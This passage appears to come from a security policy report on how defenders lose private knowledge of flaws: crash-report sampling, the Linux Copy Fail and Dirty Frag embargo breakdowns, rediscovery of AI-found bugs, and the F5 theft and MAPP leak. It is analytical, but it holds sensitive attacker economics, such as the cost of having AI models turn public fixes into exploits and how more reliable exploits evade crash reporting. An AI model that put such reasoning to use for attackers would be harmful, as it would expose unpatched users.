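A fault that affects five million users will produce reports even at the lowest sampling rate. An attacker who uses a flaw once against each of fifty people will probably escape detection by GWP-ASan. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the vendor has a 4.9% chance of receiving a report, and it would take about 700 uses to raise that chance to 50%. Attackers who return to the same targets take more risk, because ten attacks on each of the fifty people would raise the chance to 39%.

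Whether a small campaign shows up in crash reports depends more on the exploit's reliability than on the sampling. If Microsoft saw 7% of the attacks in 2008, an attacker using the same exploit on fifty targets would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one report, though someone would then have had to notice it among a billion others.

### The disputed iPhone crashes

Even expensive spyware sometimes crashes its target. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) examines an attack on iPhones that required no action from the victim. The researcher worked partly from crash logs of failed attempts, obtained in collaboration with Amnesty International. People already knew about this attack. Inferring an unknown one from crash logs alone is much harder, as a dispute between Apple and the security company iVerify shows.

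iVerify's *What's in a (Nick)name* describes crash data from nearly 50,000 iPhones, collected between April 2024 and January 2025. A few logs showed a memory error in the process that handles iMessage traffic, which occurred when the phone processed an update to a contact's name or photo. These crashes made up about 0.0016% of the logs, according to iVerify's table.

iVerify has "moderate confidence" that these crashes came from attempted attacks. The affected phones all belonged to people whom spies might plausibly target, including campaign staff, journalists and government officials. One was a senior EU official, whom Apple warned about a possible spyware attack roughly 30 days after the crash. On another phone, something changed several message folders 20 seconds after a crash, and investigators later found them empty. Spyware sometimes cleans up like this, though iVerify accepts that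 the owner may simply have deleted a lot of messages. It also says that it has no "smoking gun".

Apple rejected the conclusion. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said in a statement to SecurityWeek (*iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*) that data from Apple's devices pointed to a "conventional software bug", which Apple had fixed in iOS 18.3. He said Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack.

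iVerify's best evidence is that the crashes appeared only on the phones of likely targets. SecurityWeek puts the number of phones with this type of crash at four. If a tenth of iVerify's users were likely targets, the chance that four randomly chosen phones would all belong to them is 1 in 10,000. If half were, it is 1 in 16. iVerify says that most of its users are ordinary people, but it includes employees of technology companies and government agencies among them, and those are also two of the groups it counts as likely targets. A loose definition makes the coincidence less surprising. The four cases may not be independent either, since colleagues often use their phones in similar ways.

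Apple is in a better position to know, because it can check whether the same crash occurs on ordinary people's phones. If it does, iVerify's main argument fails. But the public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Krstić's statement includes no figures and Apple has a reason to prefer the harmless explanation.

Apple didn't have to settle that question to fix the flaw, since a memory error in such a sensitive process is worth fixing whoever triggers it. The phones' owners have more at stake, because they need to know whether someone has been reading their messages.

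### What crash reports miss

Crash reports can reveal a flaw only after someone triggers it. The attacks that led to MS08-067 had been going on for 39 days when Lambert opened the report. Attackers can also test an exploit on their own computers until it rarely fails. Lambert thinks a more reliable exploit might have stayed hidden for years if the attackers had chosen their targets carefully.

Crash reports also miss most attacks on logic flaws, because these attacks don't cause a crash. Fuzzers miss the flaws themselves for the same reason. Dirty Frag, a Linux exploit from 2026, doesn't crash the system either.

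The most valuable targets for attackers may send Microsoft the fewest crash reports. Windows asks for consent to send reports, and organisations can switch reporting off or send their reports to a private server. This protects confidential data, since a report can include a copy of a program's memory, which may contain parts of a document or a password. But it may also hide attacks on governments and large companies from Microsoft.

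The reports have sometimes helped attackers too. Glerum and colleagues explain that Windows sent the first label unencrypted to save money, so anyone who could monitor the connection could read it. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the security company Websense used such reports to find unknown attacks, and criticises Microsoft for sending them unencrypted. Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* mentions news reports that the US National Security Agency used crash reports as feedback on its own break-ins.

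Many defenders receive no crash reports. The developers of a library such as FFmpeg often get none because their code runs inside other companies' products, and any reports go to those companies. Routers and industrial equipment often don't send any. The Linux kernel has its own version of GWP-ASan, called KFENCE. Anyone can switch it on, but someone still has to collect its reports from many machines. Google does this, and KFENCE has reported more than 60 bugs in Google's own versions of the kernel. In roughly KFENCE's first two years, developers mentioned it in only 12 fixes to the public version.

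### Reading the reports with AI models

In 2008 Microsoft was short of people who could recognise an attack in a crash report. It took one expert, Lambert, to notice the report and another, Andrew, to find the flaw. Andrew had good reason to think the search would be a waste of time. If an AI model had found the flaw in an hour, Lambert wouldn't have needed to persuade anyone to look for it.

Existing models have the skills for that job, as Mythos Preview showed with a Linux flaw that syzkaller had reported, but someone had already singled out that flaw for the test. Picking one suspicious report out of a billion is a different task, and a model that raised many false alarms would create more work for people like Andrew.

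Cost is not the main obstacle. If reading a report takes 5,000 tokens, the 500,000 or so reports left by Lambert's filters would take 2.5 billion tokens a month. That would cost $275 at the price of the very small model in AISLE's FreeBSD test, and $27,500 with a model a hundred times as expensive. Without the filters, reading all billion reports with the small model would cost $550,000. A company the size of Microsoft can afford that without waiting for cheaper models, although a volunteer project couldn't.

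A training halt would leave this advantage in place, because Microsoft found the 2008 flaw with hand-written filters and two engineers, and GWP-ASan doesn't use AI. Vendors would lose whatever help future models could give in reading the reports. Those models might recognise a new kind of attack from a single crash, which is the task human analysts struggle with most.

A halt on new AI models would also deprive attackers of better tools. Newer models have become much better at writing exploits, and if they also make those exploits more reliable, there will be fewer crashes to report. Reducing an exploit's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the chance that fifty attacks produce any report from 92% to 2.5%, and a vendor can't make up for that by reading its reports more carefully. During a halt, attackers could still use existing models to improve their exploits by testing them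 on more versions of a product before using them.

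## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: Linux embargoes in 2026

Unlike a crash report, a researcher's private report can reach developers before any attack, and an embargo is meant to preserve that lead. This failed twice for Linux in spring 2026, when working exploits were public before most users could get an update. Each exploit let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

### How a Linux embargo works

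Most people get Linux through a distribution such as Ubuntu, Red Hat or Debian, which combines the kernel with other software and ships its own updates. Kernel developers write a fix and add it to the official code, and then each distribution adapts it to the kernel versions its users run, tests it and releases it.

Each group has a private mailing list. A researcher reports a flaw to the maintainers of the affected code and copies in the kernel security team, whose members are volunteers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows the team to hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to give others time for testing and large rollouts.

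Openwall, a security project, runs linux-distros, the distributions' list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and recommends fewer than 7. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their own users, and must not tell customers or colleagues who don't need to know. To join, a distribution must have a record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, since a slower one would gain little from a week's notice.

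The kernel team counts the embargo from when a fix is ready, while linux-distros counts from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. A researcher who writes to linux-distros too early could force the flaw to be disclosed before anyone has a fix, so both groups tell researchers to wait until kernel developers have accepted one.

By then the fix is often public. Linux developers review most changes on open mailing lists and publish each accepted change, called a commit. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public, but it makes an exception for the kernel. During such an embargo, the only secrets left are the exploit and the fact that the change repairs a serious flaw. In a 2022 debate about Openwall's list policy, a contributor named Jason objected that "attackers who read commit logs" already know about the flaw.

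### Copy Fail: a public fix that distributions overlooked

Copy Fail had been in the kernel's cryptographic code since 2017. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with the help of the company's AI tool, Xint Code. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* reports that the tool took about an hour to scan that part of the kernel, after a single instruction from its operator. Most of the dates below also come from InfoQ, and the last is from Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

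| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reports the flaw to the kernel security team |
| 25 March | Developers have proposed and reviewed patches |
| 1 April | The fix enters the official code, where anyone can read it |
| 22 April | The flaw gets a CVE number |
| 29 April | Theori publishes the flaw and a working exploit |
| The following days | Major distributions begin shipping fixes |
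| 1 May | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of those that attackers are using |

The fix had been public for 28 days when Theori published its exploit. Nobody had leaked anything, but the major distributions didn't know the fix was urgent and shipped it only after the exploit was published.

Theori had not warned linux-distros, and the kernel team doesn't pass on such warnings. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) that once a fix reaches the official code, "our role is over". Three days later he added that he didn't want anyone to contact linux-distros, because "it only causes more problems than it is worth".

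He also thought distributions should have noticed that Copy Fail was one of the few flaws with a severity score. But Solar Designer (2026), who helps run linux-distros, found in *CVE-2026-31431* that the kernel's volunteers had scored 168 flaws on the same day, 25 April. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, while the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. The public description of the fix was no more helpful. In it, the developers wrote that an earlier optimisation brought no benefit and made the code more complex.

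Vague wording like this makes a flaw harder for attackers to spot, but also harder for distributions, which read the same descriptions. Solar Designer wondered whether the kernel team was in effect telling distributions to ship its releases whole instead of picking out the important fixes. Kroah-Hartman hinted at this when a critic called the process hostile. "Hostile to whom?" he replied. "Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" A distribution that follows those releases closely has less need for a private warning, but many customers run older kernels that their distribution maintains itself.

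Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn linux-distros about a week before researchers publish a flaw like this one. Researchers are becoming less likely to warn the list themselves. In March the security company Qualys had announced that it would stop coordinating kernel flaws with linux-distros, because the two lists' policies were too hard to reconcile. But Qualys had found the list useful, because members reviewed and tested its patches thoroughly and prepared their updates in advance.

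### Dirty Frag: an exploit built from a public fix

Copy Fail inspired an independent researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. He found two in the kernel's networking code, one in its handling of IPsec, which encrypts connections between networks, and one in its handling of RxRPC, which a distributed file system uses. Each can be exploited only on some distributions, but Kim combined them into one exploit, Dirty Frag, that worked on every major distribution he tested.

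The timeline relies partly on Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, in *Dirty Frag*, who reconstructed it from Kim's own account and the public mailing lists.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately and posts a patch on the public networking list |
| 30 April | Kim does the same for the IPsec flaw, and nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen reports it too |
| 4 May | Chen publicly posts a different patch for the IPsec flaw |
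| 5 May | Date on the version of Chen's patch that developers accept |
| 7 May | Kim tells linux-distros about both flaws, under an embargo until 12 May |
| 7 May | Someone else publishes an exploit for the IPsec flaw, and Kim then publishes everything |
| 8 May | Kernel developers release the IPsec fix |
| 10 May | Kernel developers fix the RxRPC flaw |

The embargo was planned for five days but lasted less than one. Kim had agreed with the distributions that he would publish his exploit if a third party published one first. His account appears in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, a discussion on the forum linux.org.

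Distributions had to finish their updates after the exploit was already public. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches and mitigations by 8 May, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. On the same day, Greg Kroah-Hartman confirmed in *Dirty Frag* (2026) that the IPsec flaw was fixed in the kernel itself. Users who couldn't update yet could disable the affected components, but doing so broke their IPsec connections. Microsoft soon reported a small number of intrusions that may have involved Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

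In early accounts, Help Net Security called the other exploit a leak, and a participant in the linux.org discussion guessed that a member of a hacking group had passed it on. The exploit's author, SiCk, denied this on a public mailing list the same day. SiCk (2026) wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading the public fix, after the security researcher Brad Spengler had publicly compared the flaw to Copy Fail. SiCk had no contact with anyone on linux-distros, didn't know about the 12 May date and hadn't seen Kim's exploit. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," SiCk told iTNews. The outlet's *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* also reports that SiCk used no AI.

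This is SiCk's own account, but the circumstances support it. The fix was public, and SiCk's exploit used only the IPsec flaw, whereas someone leaking from linux-distros would have had Kim's description of both flaws. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk claimed to be the source of "at least one" exploit in circulation, so any others may have had a different origin.

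SiCk published the exploit at most about two days after the date on the accepted fix. An attacker watching the networking list could have started earlier, because Kim's first patches had been there for a week when he warned the distributions. Kim hadn't broken any rules, since the kernel team tells researchers to wait for an accepted fix before contacting linux-distros, and networking developers review fixes in public.

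Public review also missed a problem with the fix. On 13 May, Solar Designer relayed Kim's analysis that the IPsec fix had accidentally opened a new route for the same kind of attack (*Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, 2026). Developers had written that fix before SiCk's exploit appeared, so the rush that followed can't explain the mistake.

### When someone else finds the same flaw

SiCk started from a fix, but Kuan-Ting Chen found the IPsec flaw without one. In *xfrm*, Chen (2026) described reporting it with a working test and an analysis of its cause, without knowing about Kim's report or patch. If Chen had been an attacker, Kim's silence would not have protected anyone. An embargo's value therefore depends on how often people independently find the same flaw.

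Researchers probably found the same flaw on the same day at least partly because Theori had just published Copy Fail, which gave kernel researchers a good idea of where to look next.

Two 2017 studies estimated rediscovery rates and got very different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, studied about 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software that included Firefox, Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had a second discoverer within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

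The estimates differ largely because the teams counted different things. The owners of the RAND collection had chosen flaws that were good enough for an exploit and kept them secret. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a second government that found the same flaw and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports to vendors. Many people search popular software for rewards, often with the same tools, and they tend to find the same easy flaws. The RAND figure is therefore a better guide to rare flaws, though probably too low, while the higher figures better reflect what vendors usually receive.

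Either rate can be turned into the chance that a flaw stays secret. If *r* is the share of flaws that others rediscover within a year, and the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody else has found a flaw after *d* days is

S(d) = (1 − r)^(d/365)

For example, at RAND's rate, the chance after 90 days is 0.943 raised to the power 90/365, or 98.6%. The last three rows of the table use invented rates to show the effect of faster rediscovery.

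| How often others rediscover flaws | Still secret after 7 days | After 14 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% within a year (RAND) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 20% within a year (Herr and colleagues, upper estimate) | 99.6% | 99.1% | 94.6% |
| 20% within 90 days (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 98.3% | 96.6% | 80% |
| Half within 30 days | 85% | 72% | 13% |
| Half within 7 days | 50% | 25% | 0.01% |
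| Half within 1 day | 0.8% | 0.006% | Practically zero |

At the 2017 rates, a 14-day embargo almost always holds and a 90-day one usually does. If others find half of all flaws within a month, a 14-day embargo still probably holds, but a 90-day one probably doesn't. If they find half within a day, even the kernel team's 7-day embargo is too long.

But not every rediscovery does harm, since many finders report the flaw, as Chen did. Suppose one finder in ten is an attacker and new finders appear at a steady rate. If others rediscover half of all flaws within a week, the chance that no attacker has found a given flaw is 87% after 14 days and 41% after 90. If they rediscover half within a day, the chance is 38% after 14 days. Nobody knows the real share of attackers, and attackers have good reason to hide the flaws they find.

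### The kernel's rule for bugs found with AI

During 2026, several maintainers came to believe that AI models had made rediscovery too fast for embargoes to work. In late April, Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, wrote of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, went further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), writing that "embargoes now play against security" because users remain exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw while developers wait. He had already begun releasing fixes immediately, with unneeded details removed from their descriptions.

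Kroah-Hartman had seen the same thing, and said that different groups often report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Coopersmith, who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, seemed to agree with Stanley.

By June, the Linux kernel documentation's guide *security bugs* told people to treat any bug found with AI assistance as public. In November Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, merged a longer version of the guide that Tarreau had prepared. The security team's reason for the rule is that bugs found with AI assistance "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*).

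Under the November guide, the fix for an AI-found bug goes through the ordinary public process, with a description of the bug that leaves out how to exploit it. Researchers privately send the maintainers the full report and the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug). Those who find an urgent flaw without AI can still report it privately and have the fix held back, usually for no more than 7 days. The security team also prefers to receive borderline reports privately, so it doesn't miss a real vulnerability.

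The developers have another reason to prefer public fixes. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that many kernel teams automatically test patches sent to public lists, and that an automated reviewer also checks them. A private fix skips these checks and still ends up on the public lists. The flaw in the IPsec fix shows that the checks don't catch everything, but fixes are unlikely to be better without them.

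The guide's claim about same-day discovery is based on the security team's experience, and a count would be more convincing. The team could publish the share of AI-found bugs that a second person reports within 1, 7 and 14 days, with separate figures for serious flaws. If most duplicates are minor bugs that are easy to find, the hardest-to-find, most dangerous bugs might still be worth keeping secret.

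The new rule would not have saved the Dirty Frag embargo either. From 30 April to 7 May, Kim's fixes were public and his exploit was private, roughly as the guide now prescribes, but SiCk needed only the fix. The kernel developers accept this risk because they think attackers are likely to find the bug anyway, and they would rather repair it quickly.

Greg Dahlman, another developer in the discussion, doubted that shorter embargoes address the main problem. He thought AI had made flaws much easier to find without making them as easy to fix, and that dropping embargoes wouldn't change that.

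### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

A public fix is dangerous only if attackers can use it before users update. SiCk built an exploit by hand, but existing models can do the same work on many fixes at once. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for more than half of the 40 known Linux flaws it had selected. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in detail, the syzkaller finding that turned out to allow improper writes. Starting from syzkaller's report, the model wrote an exploit in half a day for under $1,000.

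Attackers reading new fixes would find this somewhat harder. Every bug on Anthropic's list was already labelled as a security flaw, while the description of Copy Fail's fix made it look like routine cleanup. The listed flaws were old enough that Mythos Preview's training data might have included discussions of them, although Carlini and colleagues doubt this explains the results. The exploit in the half-day case needed a permission that most security-conscious administrators disable.

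An attacker doesn't have to guess right the first time, though. One of Mythos Preview's harder exploits cost at most $2,000. At that price, trying all 168 flaws that the kernel's volunteers scored on 25 April would cost about $336,000. A government could afford that, and the 168 included Copy Fail, which Theori published four days later. A model could also reduce the cost by discarding unpromising flaws first, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test.

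Distributions are rarely that fast. AlmaLinux, among the quickest to respond to Dirty Frag, released its finished updates the day after Kim's disclosure. If an exploit takes half a day to develop, even AlmaLinux users were exposed for a while, and most other users had to wait longer for a fix.

### Where embargoes still help

Rediscovery weakens an embargo, but publishing the fix early can be worse. Suppose distributions need five days to prepare an update. If others rediscover half of all flaws within a week and one finder in ten is an attacker, there is a 95% chance that no attacker finds a given secret flaw in those five days. If the fix is published at the start instead, and a model can build an exploit from it in half a day, attackers could have an exploit for the remaining four and a half days. So an embargo can be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare updates and the fix stays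 secret. Tarreau's objection is more convincing when a finished fix is only waiting for a publication date.

Closed-source vendors can meet both conditions. Microsoft doesn't publish its commits, so it can write, test and package a fix before outsiders see any of it, as it did with MS08-067. Outsiders can still find flaws in the compiled program or steal the vendor's records, as happened to F5.

An embargo is also more likely to last when a flaw takes rare skill to find. At RAND's rate, nearly all such flaws would remain secret for 90 days. Some flaws found with AI may be in this group, such as the one Mythos Preview found and other models missed in Semgrep's test. The kernel's rule applies equally to a flaw like that and to one that any open-weight model would find in a minute.

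Tarreau would probably not accept this exception. He argues that bigger models only find flaws faster, and that a determined person could find the same flaws by running a small model several times. A researcher could test this on a particular flaw by running widely available models on the same code, but failing to find it wouldn't be very reassuring. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will all miss it, but a thousand runs by other people would almost certainly find it.

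Finally, some fixes need many organisations to act together. Kernel developers can repair the official code alone, but every distribution has to build its own update. Openwall considers one day a reasonable minimum for an embargo and notes that even a few hours' warning may help in extreme cases. A day or two might have been enough for distributions to prepare for Copy Fail, since the fix had existed for weeks. But each additional organisation that knows about the flaw could leak it. If 30 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 26%.

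### Would a training halt restore secrecy?

A halt to new AI models would not bring back the conditions of 2017, because people would keep using the existing models that can find kernel flaws. Theori needed only about an hour of scanning to find Copy Fail. If Tarreau is right that small models can find the same flaws with more attempts, secrecy wouldn't be fully restored even if attackers lost the strongest existing models, and a halt would let them keep those models.

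A halt also wouldn't hide the fixes. Jason described that problem in 2022, before AI models were any good at this work, and SiCk exploited it without them. The reply to the case against a halt assumes that defenders' private notice lasts. For Linux it often doesn't, with or without new models. But that also means a halt would take little private notice away from Linux maintainers.

Stopping training would close one minor route for leaks, since no new frontier model could be trained on details of an embargoed flaw. Stanley suggested that developers shouldn't use language models to write patches for such flaws. Dahlman replied that an embargo of at most 14 days is much shorter than the time it takes to train a model, so a model was unlikely to reveal the flaw to others before the embargo ended.

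A halt on new AI models would have a larger effect on the speed of attacks. Future models might turn a fix into an exploit in minutes and find flaws that currently take rare skill to find. A halt would at least slow that progress. Distributions would still be trying to catch up, but with attackers who improve more slowly, and they could use the same models as the attackers to adapt and test fixes.

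Over several years, a halt might even make rediscovery less common. Many people got similar models at about the same time and used them to search the same old code, so it isn't surprising that they found the same flaws. As developers fix those flaws, two people should be less likely to find the same one in the same week, unless a stronger model makes another set easy to find. Nobody has measured how long rediscovery would take to slow down, and the gain for Linux would be limited while attackers can read the fixes before users receive them.

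## F5 and Microsoft's partner programme: when defenders' private knowledge leaks

Linux developers can lose the benefit of an embargo when someone else finds the same flaw or reads the public fix. A closed-source vendor can keep its fixes private, but attackers can steal its records or get them from a trusted partner. In 2025 hackers stole source code and notes on unfixed flaws from F5, an American maker of network equipment. That summer, Microsoft also investigated whether a partner had leaked details of flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation.

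### The theft from F5

F5's main product, BIG-IP, sits between the internet and an organisation's servers, distributing and filtering traffic. An attacker who takes over a BIG-IP system can use it to get into the network behind it.

On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that hackers working for a government had broken into its systems. F5 wrote in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, that the hackers had "long-term, persistent access" to the systems where its engineers develop BIG-IP and keep their technical notes. The hackers copied parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that the hackers had changed the code or the build system, and outside security firms that reviewed both agreed.

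The notice doesn't give the date of the break-in. In a letter to F5 about the breach, US Senator Cassidy (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the hackers had been inside since 2023. If that is right, they had access for at least 19 months. While they could read the engineers' notes, they may also have seen any BIG-IP flaws that people reported privately to F5.

F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October, 67 days after discovering it. Listed American companies normally have to disclose a serious breach within days, but the US Justice Department decided on 12 September that a delay was justified. F5 announced its fixes at the same time as the breach, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 44 newly listed flaws in that round of updates. Until then, the hackers knew about flaws that customers couldn't fix. An earlier warning would have let customers take exposed systems off the internet, but other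 attackers would also have learned that BIG-IP had serious unfixed flaws.

The US agency CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies the same day. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that the source code could give the hackers a "technical advantage". The UK also issued an alert, and Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that a senior US official feared "catastrophic" break-ins at F5's customers.

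A week later, F5's security chief wrote in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the updates covered the high-severity flaws in the stolen files. Customers had downloaded the updates 24,000 times. According to Lowenstein Sandler, over 260,000 BIG-IP systems were exposed to the internet. One download can serve many systems, but a large share of those exposed probably still lacked the fixes.

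### Did anyone use what the hackers stole?

In October 2025 F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws in the stolen files, and of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or let an attacker run code remotely. The second statement relied on F5's assessment of its own flaws, and F5 had misjudged at least one.

The October updates fixed a flaw in the part of BIG-IP that controls who can log in. F5 at first thought attackers could only use it to knock the system offline, and rated it 7.5 out of 10 on one standard severity scale, according to NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026). On 28 March 2026 F5 raised the rating to 9.8 because attackers were using the flaw to run their own code. Customers who had delayed the update because the flaw looked minor were in much more danger than they knew.

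Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concludes that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop the exploit. This is plausible, since engineers' notes on a crash would help an attacker look for the flaw behind it. But the fix had been available for more than five months, so any skilled attacker could also have compared the old and new versions to work out what had changed. The attacks show that someone understood the flaw better than F5 did, but not how they learned about it.

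In September 2026 F5 announced another flaw in the same part of BIG-IP. Its own staff had found the flaw, but attackers were already using it, according to Security NEXT's *「BIG-IP APM」に脆弱性、悪用を確認* (2026). *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 installations were potentially at risk. The flaw was a memory error. Someone could have found it by reading the stolen code, but also by examining the compiled program, which is how the Illinois team found flaws in Windows, so this case is even weaker evidence that the theft led to attacks.

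The evidence about who broke in is also incomplete. F5 blamed a government without naming it. The news site teiss cites a Reuters report in which two people briefed on the investigation blamed state-backed hackers from China. Teiss also reports that US officials said federal networks were among the targets in the aftermath.

### SharePoint and Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws before the public learns of them, often with working demonstration code. The companies use this information to update their antivirus and network-monitoring products, so their customers have some protection before they install Microsoft's patch.

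In 2025 attackers seemed to have had the same head start:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates a SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in Berlin and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft reportedly sends alerts to MAPP partners |
| 7 July | The first known attempts to exploit the flaws take place |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers later get around |
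| 22 July | Microsoft blames three groups based in China |
| August | News outlets report that Microsoft has restricted what some partners receive |

The alert dates come from Particle News, a news aggregator, and are the least certain part of the timeline. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* also reports that the first attacks came only hours after some partners received details. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*, Microsoft identified three attackers and linked two of them to the Chinese state. The third used the flaws to install ransomware. China denied involvement.

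It is therefore well established that attackers were using the flaws before the patch came out, but it is only suspected that a MAPP partner told them about the flaws. Microsoft opened an inquiry, which Particle News reports was still under way in August.

The timing is suggestive but could be a coincidence. If the attackers knew nothing about the alerts and were equally likely to start on any day in the eight weeks before the patch, the chance of their starting in the 14 days from the first alert would be 14 in 56, or one in four. The chance of their starting on 7 July itself would be one in 56, but that figure is relevant only if they could build an exploit from an alert within hours. Microsoft may also have missed earlier attacks.

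Partners' past behaviour gives more reason to suspect a leak. Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for leaking MAPP data, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The Wire China (2025) found that another partner, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of i-Soon, a Chinese hack-for-hire company. Such a stake gives a partner a motive and a contact, but it isn't evidence that the partner leaked these flaws.

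Attackers could have learned about the flaws in other ways. After the contest in Berlin, any attacker could know that SharePoint had a flaw worth looking for, much as Linux researchers did after Copy Fail. ProPublica's coverage of the attacks also discusses Microsoft's use of engineers based in China, which Microsoft says it has ended for the US Defense Department's cloud systems. None of this shows where the attackers got their information.

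A leak would also explain only part of the damage. Particle News links break-ins on more than 400 servers to two later flaws, variants of the ones Microsoft had patched on 8 July. Attackers could have found the variants by studying the patch. If Microsoft had fixed the underlying problem the first time, a leak in June might have done much less harm.

Microsoft changed the programme without publicly establishing that anyone had leaked. Paganini (2025) reports in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* that companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government now receive a general written description instead of demonstration code. According to Windows Central, the description arrives at the same time as the patch, so these companies, about a dozen of them Chinese, lose their head start.

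Their customers lose some protection too, since a security product can't block an attack that its maker hasn't heard about. Microsoft evidently thought the new rule was worth this loss. The rule doesn't stop leaks from partners in other countries. To prevent those, Microsoft still relies on contracts and on expelling companies that break them.

### Laws that require vendors to share flaws

Microsoft can choose its partners, but laws in China and the EU also require vendors to report flaws to governments. China's law dates from 2021, and the reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026.

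| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | Flaws that a maker of network products discovers or learns about | Flaws that attackers are already using |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Stated purpose | Get flaws fixed and prevent careless publication | Let authorities warn others and coordinate the response |
| Main objection | The state can use unfixed flaws for spying | One theft could expose many unfixed flaws |

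China's 48-hour deadline for reporting flaws applies to a product's maker, so it would not cover a MAPP partner just because Microsoft had told it about a SharePoint flaw. But The Wire China reports that Chinese security firms are under legal pressure to pass on early information about flaws, including the kind that affected SharePoint. Microsoft's new rule addresses the problem that a partner can be honest with Microsoft and still have to share what it knows with a government that also employs hackers.

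European manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Jones Day (2026) says the duty covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard says it also covers products the maker no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for such flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period.

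All these reports go to one EU platform, often before a patch exists. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, calls the resulting register "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. The EU delegated act lets authorities delay passing a report on, which keeps sensitive reports within a smaller group but doesn't protect the platform itself from a break-in.

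If today's EU rule had applied when MS08-067 was discovered, for example, the platform would have held a warning about the flaw for more than three weeks before Microsoft released its fix. The authorities might have used that time to find victims.

China's rule creates the greater risk per reported flaw, because a report may give a flaw that nobody is using to its first attacker. A theft from the EU platform would give flaws already in use to more attackers. A single theft from that platform could still do more damage, because it collects proven exploitable flaws from manufacturers across the whole market.

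### What a thief can do with source code now

A thief can use information about a flaw immediately. Source code used to be much harder to use, because someone had to read it. A government could have experts study millions of lines of stolen code for months, but a gang that stole code to extort its owner usually couldn't.

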